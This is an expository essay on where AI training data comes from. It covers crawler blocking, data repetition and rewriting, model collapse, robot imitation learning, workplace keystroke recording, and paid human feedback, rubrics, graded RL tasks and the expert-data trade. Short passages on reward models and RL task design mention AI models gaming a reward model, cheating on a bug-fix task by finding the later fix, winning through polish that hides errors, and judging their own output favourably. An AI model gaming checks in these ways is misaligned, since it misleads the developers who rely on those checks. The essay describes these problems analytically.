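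*terms.txt* (2026) points out that site owners can't use robots.txt to state a price for access, separate training from search, or verify that a crawler is what it claims to be. Some news sites partly get around this by blocking every AI crawler except the one run by a company that has bought a licence.

Blocking has little effect on the exhaustion date. At 2.4-fold annual growth, losing 7% of the stock would bring the date forward by about a month, and losing half would bring it forward by less than ten months. Archives also keep pages they copied before the ban. Blocking mainly reduces the quality of the available text and the amount of recent text, which a model needs to reflect what has changed.

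### Reading the same text again

A model learns less from each extra pass over a text because it can already predict more of the text. If each pass is worth 80% of the previous one, four passes are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 passes over new text, and endless repetition is worth only five. The 80% is an assumption, but it gives the same range of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues used.

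Villalobos and colleagues based their range on experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who measured how much fresh text would produce a model as good as one trained on repeated text. Repetition could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. The fitted curve allowed gains of up to 15-fold, but Villalobos and colleagues capped them at fivefold because the higher figure would require a very large number of passes through the text. Most developers at the time made between one and four passes.

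So a developer with plenty of computing power but little text can keep training for a while by repeating the text. Villalobos and colleagues also cite an estimate that better training methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though nobody knows how much of that came from learning more from each token. If most of it did, better methods could offset much of the growth in demand for text.

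### Rewriting a text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite a document in several ways, then train a model on all the versions. Each new wording makes the model practise different predictions, while repeating the same text does not. A version that states a fact in the opposite order can get around the reversal curse, and varied wordings help a model answer questions about a fact rather than only recite it.

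But rewriting text adds nothing to what people have contributed. Fifty biographies of one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people contain only 47.6 bits of personal details, however many tokens they take up. Anything extra in a rewritten version must either come from the rewriting model's earlier training or be made up. If a scanning error turned a book's dose of 1.0 mg into 10 mg, training a new model on ten fluent versions of the error would make it more likely to repeat the wrong dose.

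Rewriting therefore helps most with facts that have been written down only once or twice, too rarely for a model to learn them. People already repeat popular facts in many texts, and rewriting repeats the rare ones using computing instead of people's time.

### When training on model output does harm

OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is not far from the number of good-quality words in Common Crawl. But when models learn mainly from other models' unchecked output, their text grows more uniform and less realistic with each generation of models, a process called model collapse.

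When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose one medical document in 1,000 mentions a particular warning sign, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the sign (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The successor then can't learn about it, and neither can later models trained the same way. Even if some documents do mention the sign, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next generation. In practice, models also learn frequencies imperfectly, and these errors build up.

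Keeping the original human documents in every generation's training set prevents this, because each new model can learn the sign from them. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and model text, or using more varied text, reduced the damage. It also helps to check answers with a program, as is possible for code and formal proofs, so that only correct ones enter the training set. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, trained entirely on machine-made examples. Nobody has an equally reliable check for an essay or a description of a patient, so mistakes in those can go unnoticed.

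Developers who collect new web pages may unknowingly collect model output. Anthropic gave this as one reason for buying books in its planning documents, Saueurs reports. In 2026 booksellers in several countries received unusual bulk orders. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) describes a request from a company called 2077AI for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. The buyers' purpose is mostly unconfirmed. ISBNdb, a book-data company, advertised pre-2022 books to AI developers as free of machine-written text, but later told Fortune that it had never launched the service.

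Developers could also pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At $7 an hour, 100,000 words would cost about $290, while a used book, already edited, costs $10, so commissioning writing makes economic sense only when it contains something that no existing text does.

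## Learning from recordings of people acting

A person who can't explain how she folds a towel can still fold one in front of a camera. A machine that learns to copy her movements picks up part of her skill without anyone having to describe it. Recordings can therefore carry tacit knowledge that rules and text leave out, as long as they include whatever the skill depends on.

### How imitation learning works

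Researchers call this method imitation learning. To teach a robot arm to fold towels, for example, an operator steers it through many folds by remote control while a computer records the camera image and the position of every motor several times a second. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the current image, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. After training, the network controls the arm. It predicts a movement from the latest image, the arm makes that movement, and the camera takes another image.

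Nearly every training image shows a towel that the operator was handling well. Once the network controls the arm, its own movements determine what the camera films. If the arm grips the towel two centimetres from the corner, the next image shows a crooked towel, which may look unlike anything in the recordings. The network's next prediction is then less reliable, and a bad movement may crumple the towel further.

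Suppose the network gets 1% of movements wrong in familiar situations, and a fold takes 100 movements. If mistakes had no lasting effect, there would be one per fold on average. But if the first mistake puts the towel in an unfamiliar state and every later movement goes wrong too, the average is 37 wrong movements per fold. In that case, for an error rate of ε and a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is close to εT²/2 when errors are rare, so it grows with the square of the task's length. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 5 steps go wrong in a task of 100 steps and 19 in a task of 200.

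This is the worst case, because a robot can often recover if its training included recoveries. In 2011 Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect them. The trained machine runs, an expert gives the right action for the situations it gets into, and the machine is trained again with those examples added. The method works well but takes more of the expert's time. Recoveries can also appear without anyone targeting them. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. Its recovery behaviour, which programmers used to write by hand, began to emerge as the set of demonstrations grew across tasks.

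A company recording people to train robots has to record in many places as well as for many hours. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which robots coped better with new settings as the number of training environments and objects grew, while extra demonstrations in each environment helped less and less.

### What each kind of recording leaves out

Web video is the most plentiful source, but it shows an action's effects without recording the action. A film of someone opening a jar doesn't record the angle of each finger joint or the force of the grip.

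In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining project worked around the missing actions in videos of the game Minecraft. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key press and mouse movement. It then trained a network to infer the player's inputs from the frames before and after them. This is easier than deciding what to do next, because the later frames show what the input did. If a block of wood cracks and breaks, the player was holding down the mouse button. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with inferred actions, 35 times as much as the contractors had recorded, and OpenAI trained a second network to imitate them. The second network learned to chop down trees and make simple tools. After further training by trial and error, it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

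A Minecraft player has only a few keys and a mouse, whereas a hand has many joints and can press harder or softer. Robot researchers now use software to estimate the positions of the joints from video. *EgoScale* (2026) reports on a robot model trained this way with first-person video from cameras worn on people's heads. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the training used 20,854 hours of this video, about 50 hours of people working with gloves and cameras arranged like the robot's, and only 4 hours of robot data. Task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of human video to 71% with 20,000. However, the robot hand moved much like a human one, so this method may work less well for a simple gripper.

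First-person video shows what the worker sees, usually including her hands. In the first release of HubEgo-100K, 12,227 people wore phones on their heads while they did their own work, such as bricklaying, sewing or repairing watches. Amirian and colleagues, whose company collected the recordings, estimate that at least one hand is visible in 94.7% of the sampled frames. The phone also records how the head moves. But the recording doesn't measure how tightly a watchmaker holds her tweezers, which may be part of what she can't put into words.

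In teleoperation, a person steers a robot while a computer records the exact motor commands, already in the form the robot needs. Collecting data this way is slow. For DROID, a widely used robot dataset, 50 people took 12 months to record 350 hours, or seven hours each. Teleoperation also loses some of the operator's skill, because she usually can't feel what the robot touches and has to work through a delay. The robot company Generalist instead collects data with "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that record small movements and images while a person does manual tasks. The wearer can feel the object and work at close to normal speed, but she can't use most of her fingers.

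### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that robots have far less data than they need. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

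He gives no word count, but a calculation from Llama 3's 11 trillion words roughly reproduces the figure. Reading them at four words a second without a break would take 2.75 trillion seconds, or about 87,000 years. For robots, the blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that the company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of data in a year, which is 1.1 years of continuous recording.

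Goldberg was using the 100,000-year figure to counter predictions of robot surgeons and butlers within five years. It is weak as a forecast because companies can record many people at once. His remark in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that "Every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data" is true of one operator. But 100,000 years is 877 million hours, which 438,000 people could record in a working year of 2,000 hours. At $20 an hour, their time would cost about $17.5 billion, far less than Mahoney's quadrillion dollars. It would cost less if people wore cameras while doing jobs they were already paid for, and far more if each of them needed a robot to steer.

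Several collections have grown well beyond one year, although most of them record people instead of robots.

| Collection | What it contains | Hours | Years of nonstop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Robots doing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| HubEgo-100K, first release (2026) | First-person video of skilled work | 10,124 | 1.2 |
| Egocentric-100K (2025) | First-person video of manual labour | 100,405 | 11 |
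| Generalist (April 2026) | Data from devices worn by people | over 500,000 | 57 |
| HumanNet (2026) | First- and third-person video, much of it from the web | 1,000,000 | 114 |

ABC-130K is the largest openly available set of robot demonstrations, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies have larger private datasets. Dataset sizes can include footage that developers may not want. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), for example, started with about 104,000 hours of video of people handling objects and kept 50,000.

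An hour of video may also add less new information than an hour of reading, because consecutive frames of someone washing a plate are nearly identical, while a page of text seldom repeats itself. We can't calculate from the ratio of 100,000 to one how many hours a robot needs, and Goldberg thinks robots may need more data than chatbots because physical work is harder.

### Can simulation or human video fill the gap?

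The blog post on a "robot GPT" answers an earlier version of Goldberg's argument with its own arithmetic. It assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second and needs 2 trillion, the size of the training set for Meta's Llama 2. That would take one robot about 6,300 years of perfect operation. Allowing for downtime and useless data, the post rounds this up to 70,000 years. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video:

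70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years.

The last two divisions reduce the time too much. If every year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the project takes 3.3 years even if all three kinds are equally useful. They probably aren't, because *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) found that 1,000 hours of first-person video prepared a model about as well as 100 hours of robot data. At that ratio, the project would take nearly six years. That is still far less than 100,000 years, though the post puts the cost of running 1,000 robots for one year at around a billion dollars. The ratio is also uncertain, because the paper compared how well the models predicted recorded actions, not how often a robot succeeded.

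Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk. Companies let a virtual robot practise on thousands of kinds of terrain, then copy the result to a real one. Handling objects is harder, because the simulator must get friction, contact and tiny changes of shape right. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that enough variety in simulation could overcome the difference between simulation and reality. His group generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 environments, and a real robot trained on this data could do tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. The group didn't try cloth, rope or tight-fitting parts, which it called an open challenge. Goldberg has these cases in mind, so the experiment doesn't settle the disagreement.

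The strongest results for human recordings come from Generalist, a company with an interest in the outcome. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by over 10,000 hours a week, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Five months later, Generalist said its next model, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model succeeded 64% of the time, and models without pretraining 19%. The pretraining used recordings of people and no robot data, and each task then needed only about an hour of robot data. Goldberg wrote that training a robot takes video combined with the robot's own motion commands, but if Generalist's figures hold up, only a small part of the data has to include those commands, at least for these tasks.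 However, the company chose the tasks and called them simple, and it acknowledges that other tasks fall short of 99%. Its devices also measure movement directly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary web video would be enough.

Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, give a reason to doubt that more video will be enough. They trained models to predict the next frames of a first-person video, given the person's movements. They tested the models on 150 clips of people and places that were not in the training data, and measured how closely the predicted hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. Increasing the training data from 300 to 30,000 hours improved both, but the overlap for objects remained well below that for hands. In one example, the predicted hands are almost exactly right, while the paper they are folding has the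 wrong shape throughout.

Drawing a skeleton of the person's arms and hands over the image improved the predicted hands more than adding data did. With the skeleton, 1,000 hours of training data gave better hands than 30,000 hours without it. Focusing the training on moving objects improved the objects too, though a large gap remained. These models predict video and don't control a robot. A robot can look at the paper as it folds instead of predicting every crease, so the result matters more for a robot that must plan ahead. It also suggests that models trained with current methods don't learn some of what a video shows.

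Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering alongside learning to get robots working before they are general-purpose, and keeping the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages. But those machines mostly repeat one job, so their data has much less variety than data from a few years of people at work. In the debate that MIT CSAIL describes, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT defended engineering models for a different reason, warning that without them we risk "systems that work, until they suddenly don't".

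### Recording office work

Recording is easier for work done on a computer, because the actions are already digital. A program can log every click and key press together with what was on the screen, so nobody has to estimate joint angles. A model that learns to predict the next click can also carry it out without a robot.

In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing a program called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its US employees. The program records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) says that it runs on specific work-related apps and websites, and quotes a memo telling staff that they can help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson told LeadDev (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026)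 that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, need real examples of how people use menus and buttons.

Critics call the tracking workplace surveillance under a different name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers to capture mouse movements*. In heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, Meta says the data is only for training AI, not for surveillance or performance reviews. That promise covers how Meta will use the data, so it does little for someone who objects to the company having it. Keystrokes and screenshots from a work app can include a complaint about a manager or a message about an illness. Employees may also worry about what the models are for. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew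 Bosworth, imagined agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

Other AI developers have asked for finished work. WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data, were asking contractors to upload actual files from past and current jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and slides, rather than summaries. The companies told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first. An intellectual property lawyer told WIRED that this was risky because it relied on contractors to decide what was confidential. The work may also belong to a former employer who never agreed to share it. OpenAI declined to comment.

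A log of an accountant's work on her computer might show that she opened last year's accounts, scrolled to a table and changed one figure. The finished spreadsheet contains the corrected figure but not the steps. Neither records why she distrusted the old figure, and her reason may have come from a phone call. A model could learn to make the same correction in similar cases if the reason usually left some trace on the screen. Otherwise, it would have to guess. The same problem limited the program that counted how often nurses charted blood pressure.

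Physical workers face similar requests. Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free because it planned to sell robotics firms the recordings from cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps. Recordings like these include people who weren't hired to make them. For HubEgo-100K, Amirian and colleagues used software to look for children, other people's faces and private text, and they cut out or withheld the footage it flagged. The software checked only one frame every two to six seconds, so it could miss a face that appeared between checks.

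### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have expected even thorough recordings to miss some of what people know. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which lorry will return half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which stock he can use if a delivery fails. Such knowledge is spread across millions of people, is often hard to put into words, and may be out of date by the next day. Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

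The same argument applies to collecting knowledge for AI. Training a model on what every shipper knew last month wouldn't enable it to identify which lorry is half empty today.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that machines are making much more of this knowledge recordable. Software can read old paper records, and models can learn some tacit skills from recordings of experts and find patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Now, they say, Walmart can work out such preferences centrally from its sales data.

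They use an economic model to show what could follow. A café chain has a head office and two local managers, and each manager's knowledge of neighbourhood tastes is useful only in combination with her shop. If that knowledge can't be transferred, total output is higher when the manager owns the shop. She can then profit from what she has learned even if talks with head office break down, which gives her more reason to learn it. If machines can record the knowledge, head office can own both, and central ownership is certain to be better when

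λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which joint control of both shops raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of her return she would keep if she ran her shop without head office. If α is one half, the model guarantees that centralising is better only if λ is greater than 2.5.

The model assumes that local knowledge has become transferable, so support for that assumption has to come from the examples. They are convincing for knowledge that leaves a digital trace as people go about their business. A till records every tub of peppermint ice cream sold, and a tracking system can report a half-empty lorry within seconds. An AI system can read such data when needed, without retraining. But the till doesn't record a customer who leaves because the shop doesn't stock what he was looking for, though the shopkeeper may have noticed him. Cameras could capture some of these cases,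 but they would add expense and reduce privacy.

Recording can also give people less reason to learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may reduce the incentive to invest in skills, and in their model a manager who doesn't own the shop puts less effort into learning what people in the neighbourhood like. An employee who expects the company to use her keystrokes to train an AI system to replace her has a similar reason to learn less, or to keep what she knows out of the recordings.

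## Asking people for answers, judgements and tasks

When neither text nor recordings contain what a machine needs, its developer can pay people to supply it. AI companies mostly buy four things from them. A model answer is a complete example of what the machine should produce. A comparison records only which of two answers a person prefers. A rubric lists what an answer should gain or lose marks for. In an automatically checked task, a person sets the problem, the machine looks for its own solution, and a program scores the result.

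### Model answers

OpenAI used example answers and comparisons to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to answer some 13,000 requests, some sent by customers and others made up by the contractors. For each request, a contractor wrote the response she thought the user wanted. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses.

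A 200-word response has about 1,200 characters, counting spaces, so it carries about 1,200 bits at Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, though many of those bits reflect only the contractor's wording. The contractor can also demonstrate only what she can do herself.

### Comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either. For 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a request and a response and outputs a score. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of responses A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

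P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose a woman writes that her father is in hospital and looks grey and restless, although his pulse is normal. Response A tells her to fetch a nurse. Response B, which reads more smoothly, says that a normal pulse means he is stable. The reward model gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, so it predicts a 35% chance that a person will prefer A. The contractor chooses A. The loss is −log₂ 0.35, or 1.5 bits. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted chance would rise to 69% and the loss would fall to 0.54 bits. A single comparison normally moves the scores much less than this, but it also affects how the reward model scores similar responses to other requests.

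InstructGPT then answered 31,000 requests that nobody had labelled, and the reward model, instead of the contractors, scored each response for reinforcement learning. OpenAI subtracted points if the model strayed too far from the version trained on example answers, because a model optimized heavily for a score can learn to give responses that the reward model overrates.

### What a bit of judgement costs

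A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits (log₂ 9!), because many of the pairs follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Raters also disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so one contractor's choice gives only about 0.15 bits about another's.

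The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to pay data in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. If a comparison takes three minutes, it costs $1.55, and it conveys at most one bit, so a bit costs at least that much. A bit of information about another trainer's choice costs about $10. A 200-word model answer that takes 20 minutes to write also costs about $10, but that is less than a cent per bit. The times are assumptions, but other plausible values wouldn't close the gap. In the three minutes a comparison takes, the trainer could convey 2,700 bits by talking at the 15 bits per second in the reconstruction of Mahoney's estimate.

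Developers still buy comparisons because the one bit is about exactly what they want to know.

### Why so few bits can change behaviour

The 33,000 rankings would have contained only about 610,000 bits even if each had covered nine responses. The example answers would add around 16 million bits if they averaged 200 words. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of two bits per parameter, the largest version of GPT-3 could store 350 billion bits. Yet people preferred the tuned version's responses to the original's 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion.

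The likely explanation is that the training mostly selected among things GPT-3 could already do. It had learned from pages where people answered questions well, answered them badly or changed the subject. Suppose it gave a direct, helpful answer one time in 1,000. Selecting that behaviour would take about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and pretraining supplies the content of the answer.

Several of Ouyang and colleagues' results support this. When they put a few well-chosen examples in GPT-3's context window, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on about a million examples from public collections of language exercises did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the 13,000 example answers,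 which were closer to what customers asked for.

Choosing between a model's answers can't supply facts the model never learned. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness, although people much preferred its responses. Choosing between two answers is also a poor way for an expert to pass on knowledge that isn't in the training text.

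### Rubrics

A rubric records some of the reasons that a comparison leaves out. For the woman's question about her father, a nurse might give five points for telling her to fetch someone now and three for asking what has changed since yesterday, and take away four for saying that a normal pulse rules out danger. A response that tells her to fetch someone but also says that the pulse rules out danger gets one point out of eight. A language model can then use the rubric to mark thousands of responses for reinforcement learning without taking any more of the nurse's time.

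Writing a rubric resembles the work of the experts who supplied rules for MYCIN, but the wording can be less exact. MYCIN could use only the terms its builders had defined, whereas a language model that marks answers can roughly interpret a word like "restless" without a definition. A rubric still leaves out any hunch that the nurse can't put into words.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that people write most rubrics, though some companies are trying to have models write them. A model's rubric costs less, but it gives the developer new knowledge only if the model can draw on a source the developer hasn't used.

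### Tasks with an automatic check

For the fourth product, people build a training environment, which is software a model can act in, and write tasks for it. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the trade for a newsletter from Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. The task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales figures. The task writer provides instructions and a reference solution, and a program called a grader compares the model's table with that solution. The model makes many attempts without needing to see the solution, and the grader scores them for reinforcement learning.

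The task's author has to get the difficulty right. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores don't help the model tell good attempts from bad ones. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, another person may try the task without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible. The author also has to prevent cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a programmer's fix in a later version of the code.

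Programmers have published a large supply of material that can be turned into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and their tests from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and kept 21,336 tasks. Each task needed at least one test that failed before the programmer's change and passed after it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model using 24,667 coding tasks, also drawn from GitHub. As with web text, people had produced most of this material for other purposes. Few accountants or nurses publish their work with a test of whether it is right, so AI developers have to pay people to create tasks in those fields.

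Barber and Denain put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should soon pay a few thousand. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, writes 500,000 tokens in each, and goes through this in five training runs:

64 × 500,000 × 5 × $15 per million tokens = $2,400.

They said it would make little sense to spend only $100 on the task when $2,400 of computing is at stake. The argument follows from its figures, but their company sells such tasks, and the $15 is a retail price that probably exceeds what the computing costs a developer. If that price fell tenfold, a $200 task would look reasonable.

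### What an expert-built set involves

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how work was collected from experts. OpenAI built GDPval to test models, not to train them, but Kourabi and Patel say the same sort of experts create training tasks. GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses and real estate brokers, with 30 tasks for each.

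OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the experts who applied. Those it accepted had 14 years' experience on average, and there were at least five for each occupation. Each expert supplied a request based on real work, any files it needed, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or legal memo. An average of five people reviewed each task, and its author revised it between reviews. By the experts' own estimates, a task took 8.6 hours on average, so the 1,320 tasks represent about 11,400 hours of work. At median US wages, that work would cost around $520,000, excluding reviews.

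For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. Leaving ties aside, each comparison gives at most one bit of information. Each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt, so evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons and cost up to $170,000.

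The expert graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Graders who picked at random would agree about half the time, so the automated grader was about 16 points above chance, roughly three quarters of the experts' 21 points. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as only 5% below the human figure, without adjusting for chance agreement.

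Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of the time, as good as or better than the human in 47.6% of comparisons. By January 2026 the figure for GPT-5.2 was around 71%, according to Kourabi and Patel. These scores apply to work that people can specify in writing, because OpenAI left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. The requests also include much of what a worker would normally have to find out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

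Most kinds of work still have no such test. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells expert data, found that 29 public tests covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a US government list of what workers do. Buying 100 training tasks for each item on that list, at $200 to $2,000 per training task, would cost between $376 million and $3.8 billion. The figure of 100 is a guess, and it may be far too low if models carry over little of what they learn this way to new situations. Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that models do carry over some of it, but that "there are fundamental limitations".

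### The trade in expert data

Scale, which supplied some of the contractors for InstructGPT, had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. In June 2025 Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of it. Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT’s expertise is now valued at $10 billion* reports that some customers then worried about whether Scale could stay neutral and protect their data. A developer's orders for expert data can reveal what its models do badly. Several AI companies mostly stopped using Scale.

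Much of the business went to Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in recruitment. Its advertisements offer doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, Dagens PS reports, while simple tasks in the wider industry pay $12 to $25 and some data labellers say they have earned as little as €3. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, figures for Mercor's finances that The Information obtained. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of it came from developers of large AI models, and about two thirds of it went to contractors. At the average of $111 an hour that Mercor advertises, the contractors' share would pay for 3.7 million hours of work in six months, almost as much as Cyc took in four decades.

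Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month (NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026)). He also says that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, though he has an interest in saying so. A rival, Surge AI, has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital.

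Training environments are a growing part of the trade. Rane said in February 2026 that more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. An environment that copies a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack, could cost around $300,000. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

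Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development computing in 2026. Developers therefore still spend far more on computing than on this kind of human knowledge. But money may not be limiting the supply. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard". Cycorp had a similar problem when it tried larger teams.

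### The limits of human raters

More graders can reduce the effect of disagreement. If each task has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes, GDPval's 70.8% agreement implies that a single grader is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, for three times the cost. But experts may disagree because they value different things, in which case a majority only shows which view is more common. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of them.

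A reward model might also learn the quirks of a few contractors. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other contractors too, though all the contractors worked from OpenAI's instructions.

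Raters can also favour work that looks right. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won most often overall and did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by five percentage points without teaching it anything about the occupations. Clients care about layout, so the graders weren't necessarily wrong to reward it. But polish can hide an error, as in the smooth but mistaken response about the father's pulse, and a reward model trained on enough choices that favour polish would learn to give polished work higher scores.

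Contractors may also use a chatbot to write what they sell as their own knowledge. The developer then pays expert rates for something it could have generated itself, and any mistakes in it come with an expert's endorsement. A researcher told Barber and Denain that the hard work of quality control includes making sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs". OpenAI required GDPval's experts to pass a video interview and a background check, but these don't show whether the experts wrote the work themselves. Accusing contractors of cheating also risks punishing honest ones. Dagens PS describes a worker who denied cheating but lost access to an account with $3,000 of unpaid work.

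As models improve, fewer people can judge their work or set problems that the models can't solve. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. Foody told The San Francisco Standard (*San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job*, 2025) that people will spend the next decade teaching machines "judgment, nuance, and taste". If he is right, much of that teaching will have to come from people who can still find the faults in a model's work.

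Using a model as the judge only partly solves this. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it judged work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own responses. An automatic check avoids the problem for proofs and software. For a nurse's assessment, the nearest equivalent is what happens to the patient, which may take hours or days to become clear and depends partly on how the staff respond.

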